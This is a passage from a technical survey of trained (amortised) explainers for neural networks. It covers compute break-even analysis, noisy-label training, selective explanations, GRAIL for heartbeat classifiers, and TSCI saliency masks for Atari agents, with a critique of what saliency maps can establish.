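The break-even formula reproduces these figures. For MDA, dividing 4.5 hours (16,200 seconds) by the saving of 13.629 seconds per image gives 1,189 images. Refinement hardly changes the break-even point against MDA, because the half second it takes is small next to the 13.6 seconds saved. Against ViT-CX, it uses up most of the saving and nearly triples the break-even point.

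The figures count elapsed hours. Training used four processors and the explanations ran on one, so if processor-hours are counted instead, the break-even points with full training and no refinement are about four times as high, at roughly 4,800, 56,000 and 77,000. The original figures also exclude the time spent pretraining the large image network inside the explainer, which Schinagl and colleagues used without further training. That seems fair for photographs, where such networks are freely available, but an explainer for an unusual kind of input might have to learn more from scratch.

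Some methods are so fast that a trained explainer never makes up its training time. LeGrad, which uses gradients inside the transformer, needs no training and takes 0.006 seconds per image, so an explainer can only improve on it in accuracy.

| Method | Seconds | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | 0.006 | 0.167 | 0.567 | 0.400 |
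| AHA | 0.016 | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.473 |
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.547 | 0.121 | 0.649 | 0.527 |
| ViT-CX | 0.860 | 0.175 | 0.571 | 0.396 |
| TIS | 1.167 | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.496 |
| MDA | 13.645 | 0.156 | 0.611 | 0.456 |

Without refinement, AHA does better than ViT-CX and MDA on the combined score but worse than TIS, so the break-even point of 14,070 against TIS assumes that somewhat worse explanations are acceptable. Matching TIS requires refinement, which raises the break-even point to 26,130. Even then, TIS stays slightly ahead on a test that dims the image according to the map, where the classifier loses 11.2 per cent of its confidence with TIS's maps and 12.5 per cent with AHA's refined ones. Schinagl and colleagues report only a small loss of quality from the short training run, so it looks like the better choice for anyone with a few thousand images to explain.

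AHA can beat MDA in a single pass through a network, even though MDA optimises the same two scores for each image separately. Schinagl and colleagues say this is because MDA ranks whole patches, while AHA scores individual pixels and so can describe the evidence more finely. Since the two methods produce different kinds of map, the result doesn't imply a negative amortisation gap, which is impossible. AHA still has a gap, because three refinement steps improve its combined score by 0.054, and the best possible maps must be at least that much better than its single-pass maps.

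AHA's training loss is nearly the same as its main test, which is a more serious version of a reviewer's complaint about CXPlain. The paper includes two other tests on a set of 5,000 images. On that set, AHA has a large lead over TIS in insertion minus deletion, 0.716 to 0.565. The lead shrinks to 0.555 against 0.543 on ROAD, which fills the removed areas with a noisy interpolation so that the shape of the mask is less informative. On MAS, which also takes the sizes of the scores into account, MDA beats AHA by 0.497 to 0.471. AHA seems to be about as accurate as the best per-input methods and far faster, with its larger margins due in good part to the choice of test.

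### When the classifier changes

Schinagl and colleagues also tested their explainer on a classifier it had not been trained on. They retrained the original vision transformer with a small white circle in every training picture of sunglasses, until it labelled all circle-marked sunglasses correctly. When applied to the new classifier, the explainer's maps still highlighted the ordinary features of the pictures. The maps moved towards the circle over up to five steps of refinement against the new classifier.

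The evidence is a few pictures, with no score. It is still a useful warning about using an old explainer on an updated model, because the quick maps looked sensible but did not show the shortcut.

A second experiment swaps explainers between two related transformers, one with patches 16 pixels wide and one with patches 32 pixels wide. On insertion minus deletion, the 16-pixel classifier's own explainer scored 0.715 and the borrowed one scored 0.650. Three refinement steps raised the borrowed explainer's score to 0.739, above that of the classifier's own. On MAS, the same steps raised it only from 0.417 to 0.427, still below the 0.471 of the classifier's own explainer, so some of the gain may be specific to the objective that refinement optimises. When the 16-pixel explainer was used on the 32-pixel classifier, refinement closed the gap on both tests.

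These comparisons use only images that the classifiers got right, and on those images both classifiers probably rely on the object itself. An explainer trained for one model and used on a similar one is most likely to mislead where the two models differ, and people often want those cases explained.

### Why noisy labels can be enough

AHA needs gradients from its target. Training an explainer on finished explanations avoids this requirement, but producing those explanations then takes most of the computation. Covert and colleagues reduce that computation by stopping early on each explanation.

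Recall that noise in the labels adds only a constant to the expected squared error, provided that the estimates are right on average. Bias does more damage. For a single input, let $g$ be the explainer's output, $a$ the true explanation and $\tilde a$ an estimate that is off by $b$ on average. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\|g-\tilde a\|^2 = \|g-(a+b)\|^2 + \text{noise variance},$$

and the best output is $a+b$. An error of $\|b\|^2$ then remains however many labels there are.

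Suppose the ball's true score is 0.6 and the rough estimates are 0.4 half the time and 0.8 the other half. Predicting 0.6 gives an expected squared error of 0.04, and predicting 0.4 gives 0.08. The best prediction is the true score, even though no label equals it. If the estimates were 0.3 and 0.7, the explainer would learn to predict 0.5 instead.

Each training image gets one noisy label, so the network averages labels across similar images, which works only if similar images have similar explanations. The argument concerns the average over all possible labels, but a training set contains only some of them, so a network large enough to memorise every label could also reproduce the noise. For a linear explainer, Covert and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining error that grows with the variance of the labels and shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training steps.

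In the main test, the explainer predicts Shapley values for an image classifier over 196 patches. Computing the exact values is infeasible, so the reference values come from KernelSHAP, a sampling method, run with a million samples per image. Even when the training labels came from only 512 samples, the explainer's predictions were much closer to the reference than the labels were. Its error was about the same as KernelSHAP's with 10,000 to 40,000 samples per image, although the labels used around a tenth as many.

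Training also takes compute, so a second comparison gave both methods the same total compute, including training. Per-input computation used 2,440 samples per image, while the amortised method used 2,257 and put the remaining 7.5 per cent of its compute into training the explainer. The amortised method had the lower error at every dataset size tested, from 250 images to 10,000, and its advantage grew with the number of images.

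An explainer trained on rough labels can save compute even on its training images, because its predictions replace labels that were too noisy to use. If the labels were computed in full, it can save compute only on new inputs.

The results with other labels fit the theory. SGD-Shapley, an estimator with a known bias, produced a poor explainer. Banzhaf values and LIME scores, two related kinds of attribution, were harder to learn than Shapley values because their scale varies from one input to the next, though the explainer was still more accurate than the labels it trained on. FastSHAP, which trains without precomputed labels, was about as accurate for the same compute. Noisy labels are better than FastSHAP mainly because they work with any unbiased estimator and an ordinary regression loss.

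Covert and colleagues also trained networks to predict how much each training example contributes to a model's accuracy, a different task with the same structure. On 50,000 small photographs, estimates from five samples per photograph had a correlation of 0.58 with the reference values, while predictions from a network trained on those estimates had a correlation of 0.81. On two tabular datasets, the benefit was small with 250 examples.

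Very noisy labels can make training fail, and nobody can predict how much compute the labels need for a given accuracy. These results are also averages over a dataset, so some explanations can be very bad even when the average error is low.

### Sending doubtful cases to a slower method

*Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) starts with a language model that classified a restaurant review as negative. A computationally intensive explanation method identified the words "not amazing" as important, but the trained explainer missed them and highlighted "Better than" instead. The paper's remedy is to predict which inputs the explainer will get wrong and use extra computation only on those.

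They test two ways of flagging doubtful outputs. The first trains the explainer 20 times with different random seeds and measures how much the 20 answers for each input disagree. This resembles CXPlain's ensemble, except that all 20 runs use the same training examples. The second trains one additional network to predict the explainer's squared error on each input.

The additional network takes far less compute, but it can make an input look doubtful merely because its explanation is hard to estimate by sampling. Exact explanations take too much compute to use as a reference, so the network learns from the distance between the explainer's output and a sampled estimate. By the algebra above, that distance is on average the explainer's true error plus the variance of the estimate. A little more sampling helps least on inputs where this variance is high.

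The user chooses what share of inputs keeps the quick explanation. The method then sets a threshold so that this share of a separate calibration set falls below it. If later inputs are harder than the calibration set, more of them will exceed the threshold and the method will need more computation.

An input above the threshold gets a blend of two explanations:

$$\lambda\,g(x) + (1-\lambda)\,\tilde a(x),$$

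where $g(x)$ is the trained explainer's output and $\tilde a(x)$ a new estimate made by running the target model on altered copies of $x$. Keeping part of a doubtful output may seem strange, but two imperfect answers can be better than either one if their errors are unrelated. Suppose the explainer's squared error is 0.04 and the estimate's is 0.06. With $\lambda = 0.6$ the blend's expected squared error is $0.36 \times 0.04 + 0.16 \times 0.06 = 0.024$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues sort inputs into groups by how doubtful they are and choose one $\lambda$ for each group, by comparing the blend with a second sampled explanation on the calibration set.

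The experiments cover two classifiers of tabular data and two language models that classify text. The table gives the trained explainer's average squared error against the compute-intensive explanations, for all inputs and for the half that the method flags as most trustworthy.

| Task | Error on all inputs | Error on the trusted half |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| News article widely shared | 0.032 | 0.025 |
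| Restaurant review positive or negative | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Text toxic or not | 0.032 | 0.007 |

Flagging reduces the error by nearly four fifths for income and toxicity, but by only about a fifth for news articles. On the two text tasks, the additional network identified the bad explanations almost as well as an oracle with access to the true errors.

Blending also did better than replacing the doubtful explanations with new estimates. On two of the four tasks, the new estimates were less accurate than the trained explainer, so replacing its outputs increased the average error, while blending still reduced it. On the other two, the new estimates were more accurate than the explainer, and blending was more accurate still.

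Most importantly, errors in the worst-explained group fell on all four datasets when the most doubtful 20 per cent of inputs received the blend. For the restaurant reviews, the worst 4 per cent of explanations then ranked the words more accurately than the worst 10 per cent had before. With 60 per cent of the reviews blended, hiding the top-ranked words degraded the classifier's performance nearly as much as it did with the compute-intensive explanations, at least for the top 30 per cent of words. The method requires new queries to the target model, so it cannot repair an explanation when only a log remains.

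### A thousandfold saving on heartbeats

*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains classifiers of time series such as electrocardiograms. It divides a heartbeat into the regions that cardiologists name, such as the sharp spike called the QRS complex, and scores each region's contribution to the diagnosis. The scores are Owen values, a form of Shapley value for grouped features. When GRAIL removes a region, a statistical generator samples a plausible replacement, so the classifier's input always resembles a real heartbeat.

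At the standard setting, GRAIL takes 17.9 seconds to explain a single beat because it adds the features back in 128 random orders, with three random fillings of the gaps. GRAIL-FAST, a network trained on the same problem, takes about a thousandth of that time when medians are compared. The first explanation in each run includes a warm-up of about 1.6 seconds, so comparing means lowers the speedup to between 33 and 257 times. The median is the better guide for a monitor that runs all day, since it warms up only once.

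The fast method is considerably less accurate than the exact one. Menadjiev and colleagues measure faithfulness as the correlation between a region's score and the classifier's response when the generator replaces that region. On electrocardiograms, the exact method scores 0.872 and the fast one 0.556. They describe the fast method as tracking the exact one on real data, which seems generous for a drop of more than a third. They report that its faithfulness degrades on synthetic signals with little structure, and recommend it only for real data.

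GRAIL-FAST may also have no advantage in speed or this kind of faithfulness over TS-MULE, a simpler method that applies LIME to segments of the signal. TS-MULE scores 0.649 on the same measure in one of the paper's tables and takes 0.02 seconds per beat with no training. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different runs on different numbers of beats.

The test favours the exact method because both use the same generator to replace regions. When the test uses a cruder replacement, the exact method scores 0.374 on electrocardiograms, and several older methods score higher, up to 0.517. The fast version scores well below its teacher, the exact method, but the exact method's lead over other methods depends partly on how the test removes a region.

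GRAIL-FAST's scores, like the original's, add up exactly to the difference between the classifier's output on the beat and its average output with every region replaced. GRAIL-FAST ensures this with a final step that adjusts the scores. A correct total doesn't mean that each region has the right score. If the correct scores are 3 for the QRS complex and 1 for the rest of the beat, scores of 1 and 3 would give the same total.

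Menadjiev and colleagues describe two designs for the fast network. The first trains on a cruder kind of replacement. The second learns from exact Owen values for 400 to 1,000 signals, which would take two to five hours to compute if each signal took the full 17.9 seconds. It also receives a profile of how the classifier reacts when parts of the signal are hidden, so it has to query the classifier for every new explanation.

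### How much per-input work to keep

If a share $s$ of inputs goes on to a slower method that costs $c_{\text{slow}}$ each, the break-even point becomes

$$n^* = \frac{T}{c_{\text{input}} - c_{\text{pass}} - s\,c_{\text{slow}}}.$$

In the earlier illustration, where a per-input search took 10 seconds, the explainer broke even after about 1,441 explanations. Sending a fifth of the inputs to the full search raises this to about 1,802. If blending shortens those searches to 2 seconds, the break-even point is about 1,502. Using search for the worst fifth therefore delays break-even by a fairly small amount, provided that flagging those inputs takes little compute. Training 20 explainers to measure their disagreement would multiply much of $T$ by 20, so the single additional network is preferable where it works.

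For a large archive of stored inputs, Covert and colleagues' results favour doing a little computation for every input and then training an explainer to remove the noise. If the explanations will inform decisions about individual cases, the selective method is the better choice. It could start with a fallback for perhaps a fifth of inputs, and more if the worst cases still look bad.

In live use, the paddle agent makes a decision every 0.067 seconds, which is enough time for AHA's single pass but not for three steps of refinement. It makes sense to show the single-pass map throughout and refine it for the moments somebody wants to examine. Refinement or a full per-input search is also safer after any update to the target.

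Of the four, GRAIL supports the most cautious mix of fast and slow explanations. Its fast version could help choose which heartbeats to examine more closely, but a cardiologist who wants to know why the classifier flagged a particular patient should wait 17.9 seconds for the slower version.

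## TSCI, causal masks over time for Atari agents

TSCI (temporal-spatial causal interpretation) is a trained explainer for agents that play Atari games, whereas CXPlain, AHA and GRAIL each explain one classification at a time. It gives each of the last few frames its own mask, so a viewer can see whether an object such as a car mattered more in the newest frame than in the one before. Most of the design comes from SSINet, which some of the same researchers published a year earlier.

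### The same action from less of the screen

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, set two requirements for SSINet, their self-supervised interpretable network. The agent should act almost the same on the masked screen as on the full one, and the mask should keep as little of the screen as possible. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $s$ the screen and $g(s)$ the mask, the loss for one screen is

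$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big\|\pi(g(s)\odot s)-\pi(s)\big\|_2^2+\alpha\,\|g(s)\|_1 .$$

The second term adds up the values in the mask, so $\alpha$ sets the penalty for keeping a pixel. Without this penalty, a mask that hid nothing would be perfect. Shi and colleagues also used $\alpha$ to rank features. On Duckietown, a driving simulator, they raised $\alpha$ in steps and checked which parts of the picture the mask still kept. It kept nearby lane markings at higher values of $\alpha$ than distant ones.

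The training data are 50,000 screens from the agent's play, with the actions it took. The method is self-supervised because nobody has to label the data.

Multiplying a screen by its mask turns the hidden pixels black. One of the important objects in the game *Tennis* is already black, so hiding it would change nothing, and training would not favor a mask that keeps it. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a small value to every pixel. CXPlain had the same problem with the black backgrounds of handwritten digits.

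On nine of ten Duckietown maps, the agent earned more reward with masked screens than with full ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the masks retain the relevant information and filter out the rest. But if hiding the background improves the driving, the background was affecting it, and a mask that leaves it out conceals a cause of the agent's mistakes. The two requirements allow this because the agent only has to choose nearly the same action on each masked screen as on the full one, and small differences can add up over a whole drive.

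In Atari games, the agent receives four stacked frames, and SSINet applies a single mask to all of them, so it cannot show that the ball mattered in one frame but not in another.

### How TSCI defines a cause

TSCI treats the agent's input as a set of features, each followed through the last few frames. In the paddle game, the ball's appearance in all four frames would be one feature. Shi and colleagues adapt Granger's idea to say that a group of features causes the agent's actions if the agent chooses better actions with all the information than without that group.

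"Better" here means closer to the optimal action $a^*$. At time $t$ the agent's error is

$$\varepsilon_t=\mathcal{L}(a_t^*,a_t)+\alpha\,\|v^*-v\|_2 .$$

In this formula, $\mathcal{L}$ is a distance between actions, $v$ is the agent's estimate of its future reward, and $v^*$ is the value under optimal play. The weight $\alpha$ is small and unrelated to SSINet's pixel penalty. Shi and colleagues make the value term optional because some agents have no value estimate. For continuous actions such as steering angles, $\mathcal{L}$ is Euclidean distance. For discrete actions such as button presses, it is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one set of action probabilities into another.

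The contribution of a group $D_s$ is the rise in error when the agent has to do without it, added up over an episode:

$$\Delta\varepsilon(D_s)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\Big(\varepsilon_t^{\text{without }D_s}-\varepsilon_t^{\text{all}}\Big).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1 and usually a little below it, so later errors count for less. If the total is positive, the group is supposed to contain at least one cause. TSCI looks for a set of causes that meets a stricter condition, that every non-empty subset makes a positive contribution.

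CXPlain could measure a rise in error because its training examples came with correct answers. The optimal actions in an Atari game aren't known, so TSCI cannot measure it directly.

### Getting rid of the optimal action

The way out is to look for features that the agent can do without. Let $a^{\text{kept}}$ be the agent's output when it sees only the features that the mask keeps, and $a^{\text{all}}$ its output on the full input. Going from $a^*$ to $a^{\text{kept}}$ directly can't be longer than going by way of $a^{\text{all}}$. This is the triangle inequality, and rearranging it gives

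$$\mathcal{L}(a^*,a^{\text{kept}})-\mathcal{L}(a^*,a^{\text{all}})\;\le\;\mathcal{L}(a^{\text{kept}},a^{\text{all}}).$$

The rise in error on the left side cannot be calculated, but anyone who can run the agent can compute the right side, which compares two of its outputs. The same step removes $v^*$ from the value term. Summing the right-hand sides over time gives an upper bound on the contribution of all the hidden features. The bound is never negative, so if training pushes it to zero, the hidden features cannot have been improving the agent's actions.

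Suppose that moving right is optimal in the paddle game and that all three moves are equally far apart. The Wasserstein distance is then half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. On the full screen, the agent assigns 0.80 to moving right, 0.15 to staying put and 0.05 to moving left, so its distance from always moving right is 0.20. Suppose that hiding the score counter changes these probabilities to 0.64, 0.31 and 0.05. The distance from optimal then rises by 0.16, to 0.36. The distance between the agent's two outputs is also 0.16, so the bound holds with equality.

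Now suppose that the counter distracts the agent, and hiding it changes the probabilities to 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The error falls by 0.10. By TSCI's definition the counter is not a cause, because it makes the agent's action worse. But the two outputs are still 0.10 apart, so training penalises a mask that hides the counter. The bound is stricter than the definition, which seems better for explaining an agent, since a distraction is part of the reason for what the agent did. TSCI trains on whether the agent's own behaviour stays the same, and the optimal action plays no further part in the method.

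The final loss is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\Big(\mathcal{L}\big(\pi(g(s_t)\odot s_t),\pi(s_t)\big)+\alpha\,\big\|v(g(s_t)\odot s_t)-v(s_t)\big\|_2\Big)-\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T}\|1-g(s_t)\|_1 .$$

The last term rewards the explainer for hiding pixels. Mask values lie between 0 and 1, so $\|1-g\|_1$ is the number of pixels minus $\|g\|_1$, and rewarding hidden pixels is equivalent to penalizing kept ones with weight $\beta$. The loss TSCI derives is close to SSINet's, but it uses a different distance between actions and adds a value term and a discounted sum over time.

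### How much the sum over time adds

The sum adds very little for an agent without memory, although Shi and colleagues present it as the part that lets TSCI explain long-term behaviour instead of single actions. The training screens come from episodes that the agent played with nothing hidden, so masking the ball at step 10 doesn't change the recorded screen at step 11. Each term is then a weighted single-step loss that depends on one input and its mask, so one could train on the steps separately with the same weights.

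With $\gamma=0.99$, the value in the SSINet experiments, matching the agent's action at the last of 64 steps counts 0.53 times as much as at the first. The penalty for keeping pixels isn't discounted, so relative to the action-matching term, it is nearly twice as strong at the last step as at the first. A situation that tends to come late in an episode could get a smaller mask for that reason alone.

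When the agent has a memory, the sum can also capture how masking one screen affects later actions. The agent in the paper's architecture diagram contains a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a layer that carries a summary of past inputs from one step to the next. TSCI trains on whole episodes, so hiding the ball at step 10 can alter the agent's memory and, through it, the action at step 15, provided that training feeds the masked screens through the GRU in order. Even then, the loss doesn't account for how a different action would change what happens next in the game.

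### An explainer made partly from the agent

The explainer is a U-Net, like one of CXPlain's explainers. Its encoder compresses a picture and its decoder expands the result to full size. TSCI reuses the agent's feature extractor as the encoder and freezes its weights, so training changes only the decoder. Shi and colleagues expect this to reduce overfitting and keep the masks consistent with the agent, which is sensible because the decoder works from features the agent computes.

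They trained the agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and had them play 10,000 episodes of 64 steps each. This produced 640,000 inputs, nearly 13 times as many as SSINet used. At fifteen decisions a second, the paddle agent would need almost 12 hours to produce that many, although game emulators can run much faster than real time.

The explainer has no memory, even when the agent does. Shi and colleagues consider memory unnecessary because the input already contains several frames. TSCI does run on recurrent agents, as the paper claims, but its masks cannot show what the agent remembered. For example, if two moments in a game have the same last four frames but the agent remembers different things from earlier, it may move left in one and right in the other. The explainer receives the same input both times, so it must produce the same mask.

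### New players trained on selected pixels

In *Enduro*, a racing game, TSCI's masks highlight cars in the last two frames and give the same cars less importance in older frames. This is plausible, since an agent needs at least two views of a car to tell how fast it is approaching. Shi and colleagues warn that the shading shows only relative importance, so a faint car in the oldest frame may still matter. How faint it looks also depends on the choice of $\beta$.

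To measure the quality of the masks, they also trained new policies for each explanation method that received only the pixels the method selected, and recorded the average score over five training runs. SARFA measures how hiding a feature affects the chosen action specifically. The perturbation method blurs one region at a time and measures the change in the agent's output, and the gradient method measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

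| Pixels selected by | *Enduro* | *Seaquest* |
|---|---|---|
| TSCI | 2,903 | 2,517 |
| SSINet | 2,755 | 2,357 |
| SARFA | 2,369 | 2,085 |
| Perturbation | 1,741 | 1,830 |
| Gradient | 819 | 836 |

The SSINet scores come from the 2020 paper, and TSCI's comparison leaves them out. The perturbation and gradient scores are the same in both papers, so the researchers probably reused the earlier runs and the rows should be comparable. On that assumption, TSCI beats SARFA by more than 20 per cent in both games but beats SSINet, its predecessor, by only 5 and 7 per cent. With five runs per score and no measure of how much they varied, the smaller gap could be due to chance.

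A larger problem is that the test trains a new agent on the selected pixels, so the score measures how well that agent can learn from them, not what the original agent relied on. If the paddle agent depends on the counter and hardly uses the ball, a faithful mask would show the counter, but a new policy that could see only the counter would play terribly. A mask around the ball would score well despite being unfaithful. The test therefore rewards masks that show what is useful for the game, which matches what the original agent used only if that agent played sensibly.

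New policies can also exploit the mask itself. The explainer sees the whole screen before drawing the mask, so the position of the visible patch may carry information about objects outside it. The paper doesn't mention requiring every method to keep the same number of pixels, or give a score for policies trained on the full screen. Both would make the scores easier to interpret. The experiment is still good evidence that TSCI's masks keep what a player needs, and that the gradient maps mostly don't.

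### Does the masked agent play the same way?

The second comparison keeps the original agent, which makes it a better test of faithfulness. Shi and colleagues started two games from the same position and measured how far they diverged. In one game the agent saw full screens, and in the other it saw only what the explainer kept.

Shi and colleagues ran this with three explainers that had the same architecture but different training objectives. The first used TSCI's sum over an episode. The second was based on CXPlain but applied the triangle-inequality bound to one input at a time, which is very different from the original procedure. The third used imitation learning, which treats the agent's action as the correct class and trains the explainer so that the agent still picks that class on the masked screen. They added a value term to the second and third to make the comparison fairer.

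With all three, the masked agent scored at least as well on average as the agent with full screens. TSCI did better on the other measures: the difference in action probabilities between the two games, the difference in the agent's value estimates, and what the paper calls temporal causality error.

Temporal causality error is TSCI's own training loss without the discount or the pixel penalty, so TSCI was likely to do best on it. The other two measures are more independent. However, one of them, "state matching error", compares the agent's value estimates rather than the states themselves, so two quite different game positions count as a match if the agent predicts the same reward from both. All results are averages over seven episodes.

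The comparison suggests that training on episodes helps. The benefit probably comes from training through the agent's GRU, since the sum adds almost nothing for an agent without memory. Repeating the comparison on an agent without a GRU would test this explanation, and the advantage should largely disappear.

Shi and colleagues take the high returns as a sign that hiding the background does no harm. Where the return is higher than the original agent's, the Duckietown problem recurs, because an agent that plays better with parts of the screen hidden was responding to those parts.

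### Hiding frames

The paper's most informative experiments test the agent directly. Shi and colleagues blacked out part of the picture in some of the four frames and let the unchanged agent keep playing. They label each scheme by the frames it affects, where frame 4 is the newest.

Hiding part of frame 1, 2 or 3 alone caused no obvious drop in score, but hiding part of frame 4, the newest, lowered it more. Hiding parts of frames 3 and 4 together lowered the score further, and the agent's performance nearly collapsed when parts of frames 2 to 4 or all four were hidden. Hiding parts of frames 1 to 3 hurt less than that because the newest frame was still intact. The agent evidently uses both the latest frame and the changes between frames.

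The black patches may confuse the agent simply because it never saw any in training. Shi and colleagues partly address this concern by showing that the agent plays as well as before when TSCI's own masks darken most of the screen, so darkness alone does not ruin its play. However, the patches have a different shape from the masks, and the agent may mistake them for objects.

To explain the scores, Shi and colleagues looked at TSCI's masks under each scheme. When only frame 3 or frame 4 had a patch, the new mask put more weight on earlier frames. They describe this as the agent shifting its attention and partly recovering the lost information.

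They trained a new TSCI network for each scheme, which was reasonable because an explainer that had seen only ordinary screens could well fail on screens with black patches. But each network could then be reused only on the kind of screen it had seen in training, so finding out what the agent would rely on if something else were missing requires training another one. The paper names eight schemes, so the one-time training effort $T$ becomes roughly nine times as large once the ordinary explainer is included.

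Shi and colleagues also tested whether a recurrent agent needs stacked frames, since it could in principle remember the earlier ones. They trained five agents. Four had a recurrent layer and received between one and four frames at a time, and the fifth had no recurrent layer. The recurrent agent with a single frame played badly, and more frames helped. Leaving out the recurrent layer made no significant difference.

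These scores are useful to anyone designing an agent, but the masks add less. On the single-frame agent, TSCI highlighted the green background of the current frame more than the lane lines in earlier frames, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the agent mistakenly neglected the past. They may be right. The low score shows that the agent didn't use the earlier frames well, but the masks don't establish how it failed.

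### Two cues where one would do

The frame experiments also point to a weakness in TSCI's objective. If hiding any one of the first three frames makes no obvious difference, the frames presumably contain much of the same information. The objective favors the smallest part of the input that preserves the action, so when either of two parts is enough, it doesn't reward keeping both.

The paddle agent from the discussion of CXPlain moves right if either the ball or the lamp indicates right. It gives right a probability of 0.80 when at least one of them is visible, and 0.20 when neither is. Suppose that the ball covers 16 pixels and the lamp 4, and that each pixel kept adds 0.002 to the loss. The losses below leave out the value term and the rest of the screen.

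| Mask keeps | Change in output | Charge for pixels | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and lamp | 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Ball only | 0 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Lamp only | 0 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Neither | 0.60 | 0 | 0.600 |

The best mask shows only the lamp. The agent uses the ball in exactly the same way, but the mask leaves it out because the lamp is smaller. If the lamp broke, the agent would play as before, though somebody who saw this mask would expect it to fail.

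TSCI's formal definition finds no cause in this example, while the trained mask finds one and the agent uses two. The definition requires every part of the set of causes to make a positive contribution. Hiding only the ball or only the lamp changes nothing, so neither can belong to the set. Shi and colleagues describe the trainable objective as an easy-to-implement variant of the definition, but the two are not equivalent when features can substitute for each other.

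TSCI at least improves on CXPlain, which gave both cues a score of zero on this example. A TSCI mask is best read as meaning that the visible parts were enough to produce the action. Even this weaker reading needs care, because a masked screen is an unusual input and the agent may choose the same action on it for a different reason.

The frame experiments are hard to interpret for the same reason. When frame 4 has a patch and the new mask highlights frame 3, the agent may have begun to rely more on frame 3. Or frame 3 may have contributed all along, and the first explainer left it faint because frame 4 was nearly enough. The masks look the same in both cases. An experimenter could help distinguish them by measuring how far the action probabilities move when both frames have patches, compared with either one alone.

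### Access and speed

Shi and colleagues stress that TSCI doesn't require adapting or retraining the agent. They also write that their causal relation requires no direct access to the process that produces the agent's output. That is true of the definition, which compares outputs, but training the explainer requires the agent's weights, both to copy the feature extractor and to pass gradients back through the agent to the decoder. Someone who can only query the agent therefore couldn't train the explainer.

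TSCI still needs access to the agent's internals after training, because the finished explainer contains part of the agent. Dabkowski and Gal's masking network, by contrast, can run without the classifier once it is trained. A company that gave a TSCI explainer to an auditor would also be handing over the agent's feature extractor. Because the decoder relies on that extractor, it probably won't work on another agent, whose features would mean different things. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, 2023) describes a method with much lighter requirements, which infers which states were critical from recordings of an agent's behaviour. However, it identifies important moments rather than the important parts of the screen that a mask would show.

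The TSCI paper also claims high efficiency once the explainer is trained, but its main text gives no training time, time per mask or speed comparison. The claim is still plausible, because a mask takes one pass through a fairly small network, and if the agent is running at the same time, it has already run the encoder.

Blurring one patch for every five pixels across and down an 84 by 84 screen makes a grid of about 17 by 17, so a perturbation map takes around 290 runs of the agent. If TSCI trained for 30 passes over its data, as SSINet did, it ran the agent on 19.2 million masked inputs. Backward passes typically take about twice as long as forward ones, so training took the equivalent of 57.6 million runs. TSCI would therefore have to produce roughly 200,000 explanations, covering a little under four hours of the paddle agent's play, before it saved computation over perturbation maps. This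 estimate ignores the decoder and depends on the assumed 30 passes. TSCI may never save computation over the gradient method, which takes one forward and one backward pass per map.

### What a saliency map can establish

Before TSCI appeared, *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) argued that researchers were drawing conclusions about agents that their saliency maps could not support. A saliency map is any picture that highlights the important parts of an input, which includes TSCI's masks. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them used such maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about an agent's behaviour. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

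Some of the claims were impossible to test. For example, one paper reported that an agent in an underwater game had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would disprove this.

Atrey and colleagues recommend using a map to make a prediction that can be tested. If an object is highlighted because the agent has learned to use it in a certain way, changing that object in the game should have a certain effect. They tested three predictions with Toybox, a version of some Atari games that lets researchers edit the game's state directly. Editing the state produces a screen the game could really draw, whereas blurring or blacking out pixels usually doesn't.

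The first prediction was about *Breakout*, in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall. Agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, and the maps highlight the area around it, which suggests that the agent aims at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the bricks and the tunnel sideways. If the agent were aiming at tunnels, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as strong. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right, so the tunnel alone did not explain it.

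The second closely resembles the counter in the paddle game. In *Amidar*, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every so often, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. The agent's reward changed by different amounts, and the random and reset scores clearly reduced it, but the highlighting hardly changed. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in highlighting ran from 0.041 to 0.274, and all but one were statistically insignificant. The maps correctly showed that the displayed score mattered to the agent, but they gave almost no indication of how, and an investigator could not have used them to predict which change would reduce the reward.

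The third prediction came from watching *Amidar*, where enemies seemed to become highlighted as they approached. Over 1,000 frames, there was no substantial relation between an enemy's distance and its highlighting. Moving the enemies closer or further away made no real difference either.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but should not serve as explanations by themselves. Shi and colleagues call this conclusion contentious because, they say, the testing method does not work for recurrent agents. They also object that the method tests whether maps agree with human inspection, when the purpose of attribution is to find what the model relies on.

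The first reason is overstated. Atrey and colleagues write that repeated interventions would work poorly on recurrent agents, which can memorise, but that aspects of their approach would still apply. Difficulty in testing an agent is also a reason to be more cautious about its maps.

The second reply is stronger. If the *Breakout* agent never learned the concept of a tunnel, a map that changes when the tunnel moves may still describe the agent accurately, and the mistake is in reading the highlight as "tunnel". Atrey and colleagues would probably agree, since they point out that an agent's concepts may differ from ours, and they are criticizing the inference people draw from a map. The reply also doesn't address the *Amidar* score experiment, which used the agent's own reward as the standard of comparison.

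Shi and colleagues have not always followed their own principle either. In the SSINet paper, they scored masks on Duckietown by how well they covered the lane markings, and justified this choice of "true" features partly by its consistency with human driving experience. Their interpretation of the recurrent agent's green background as a mistake relies on a similar expectation about what a driver should look at.

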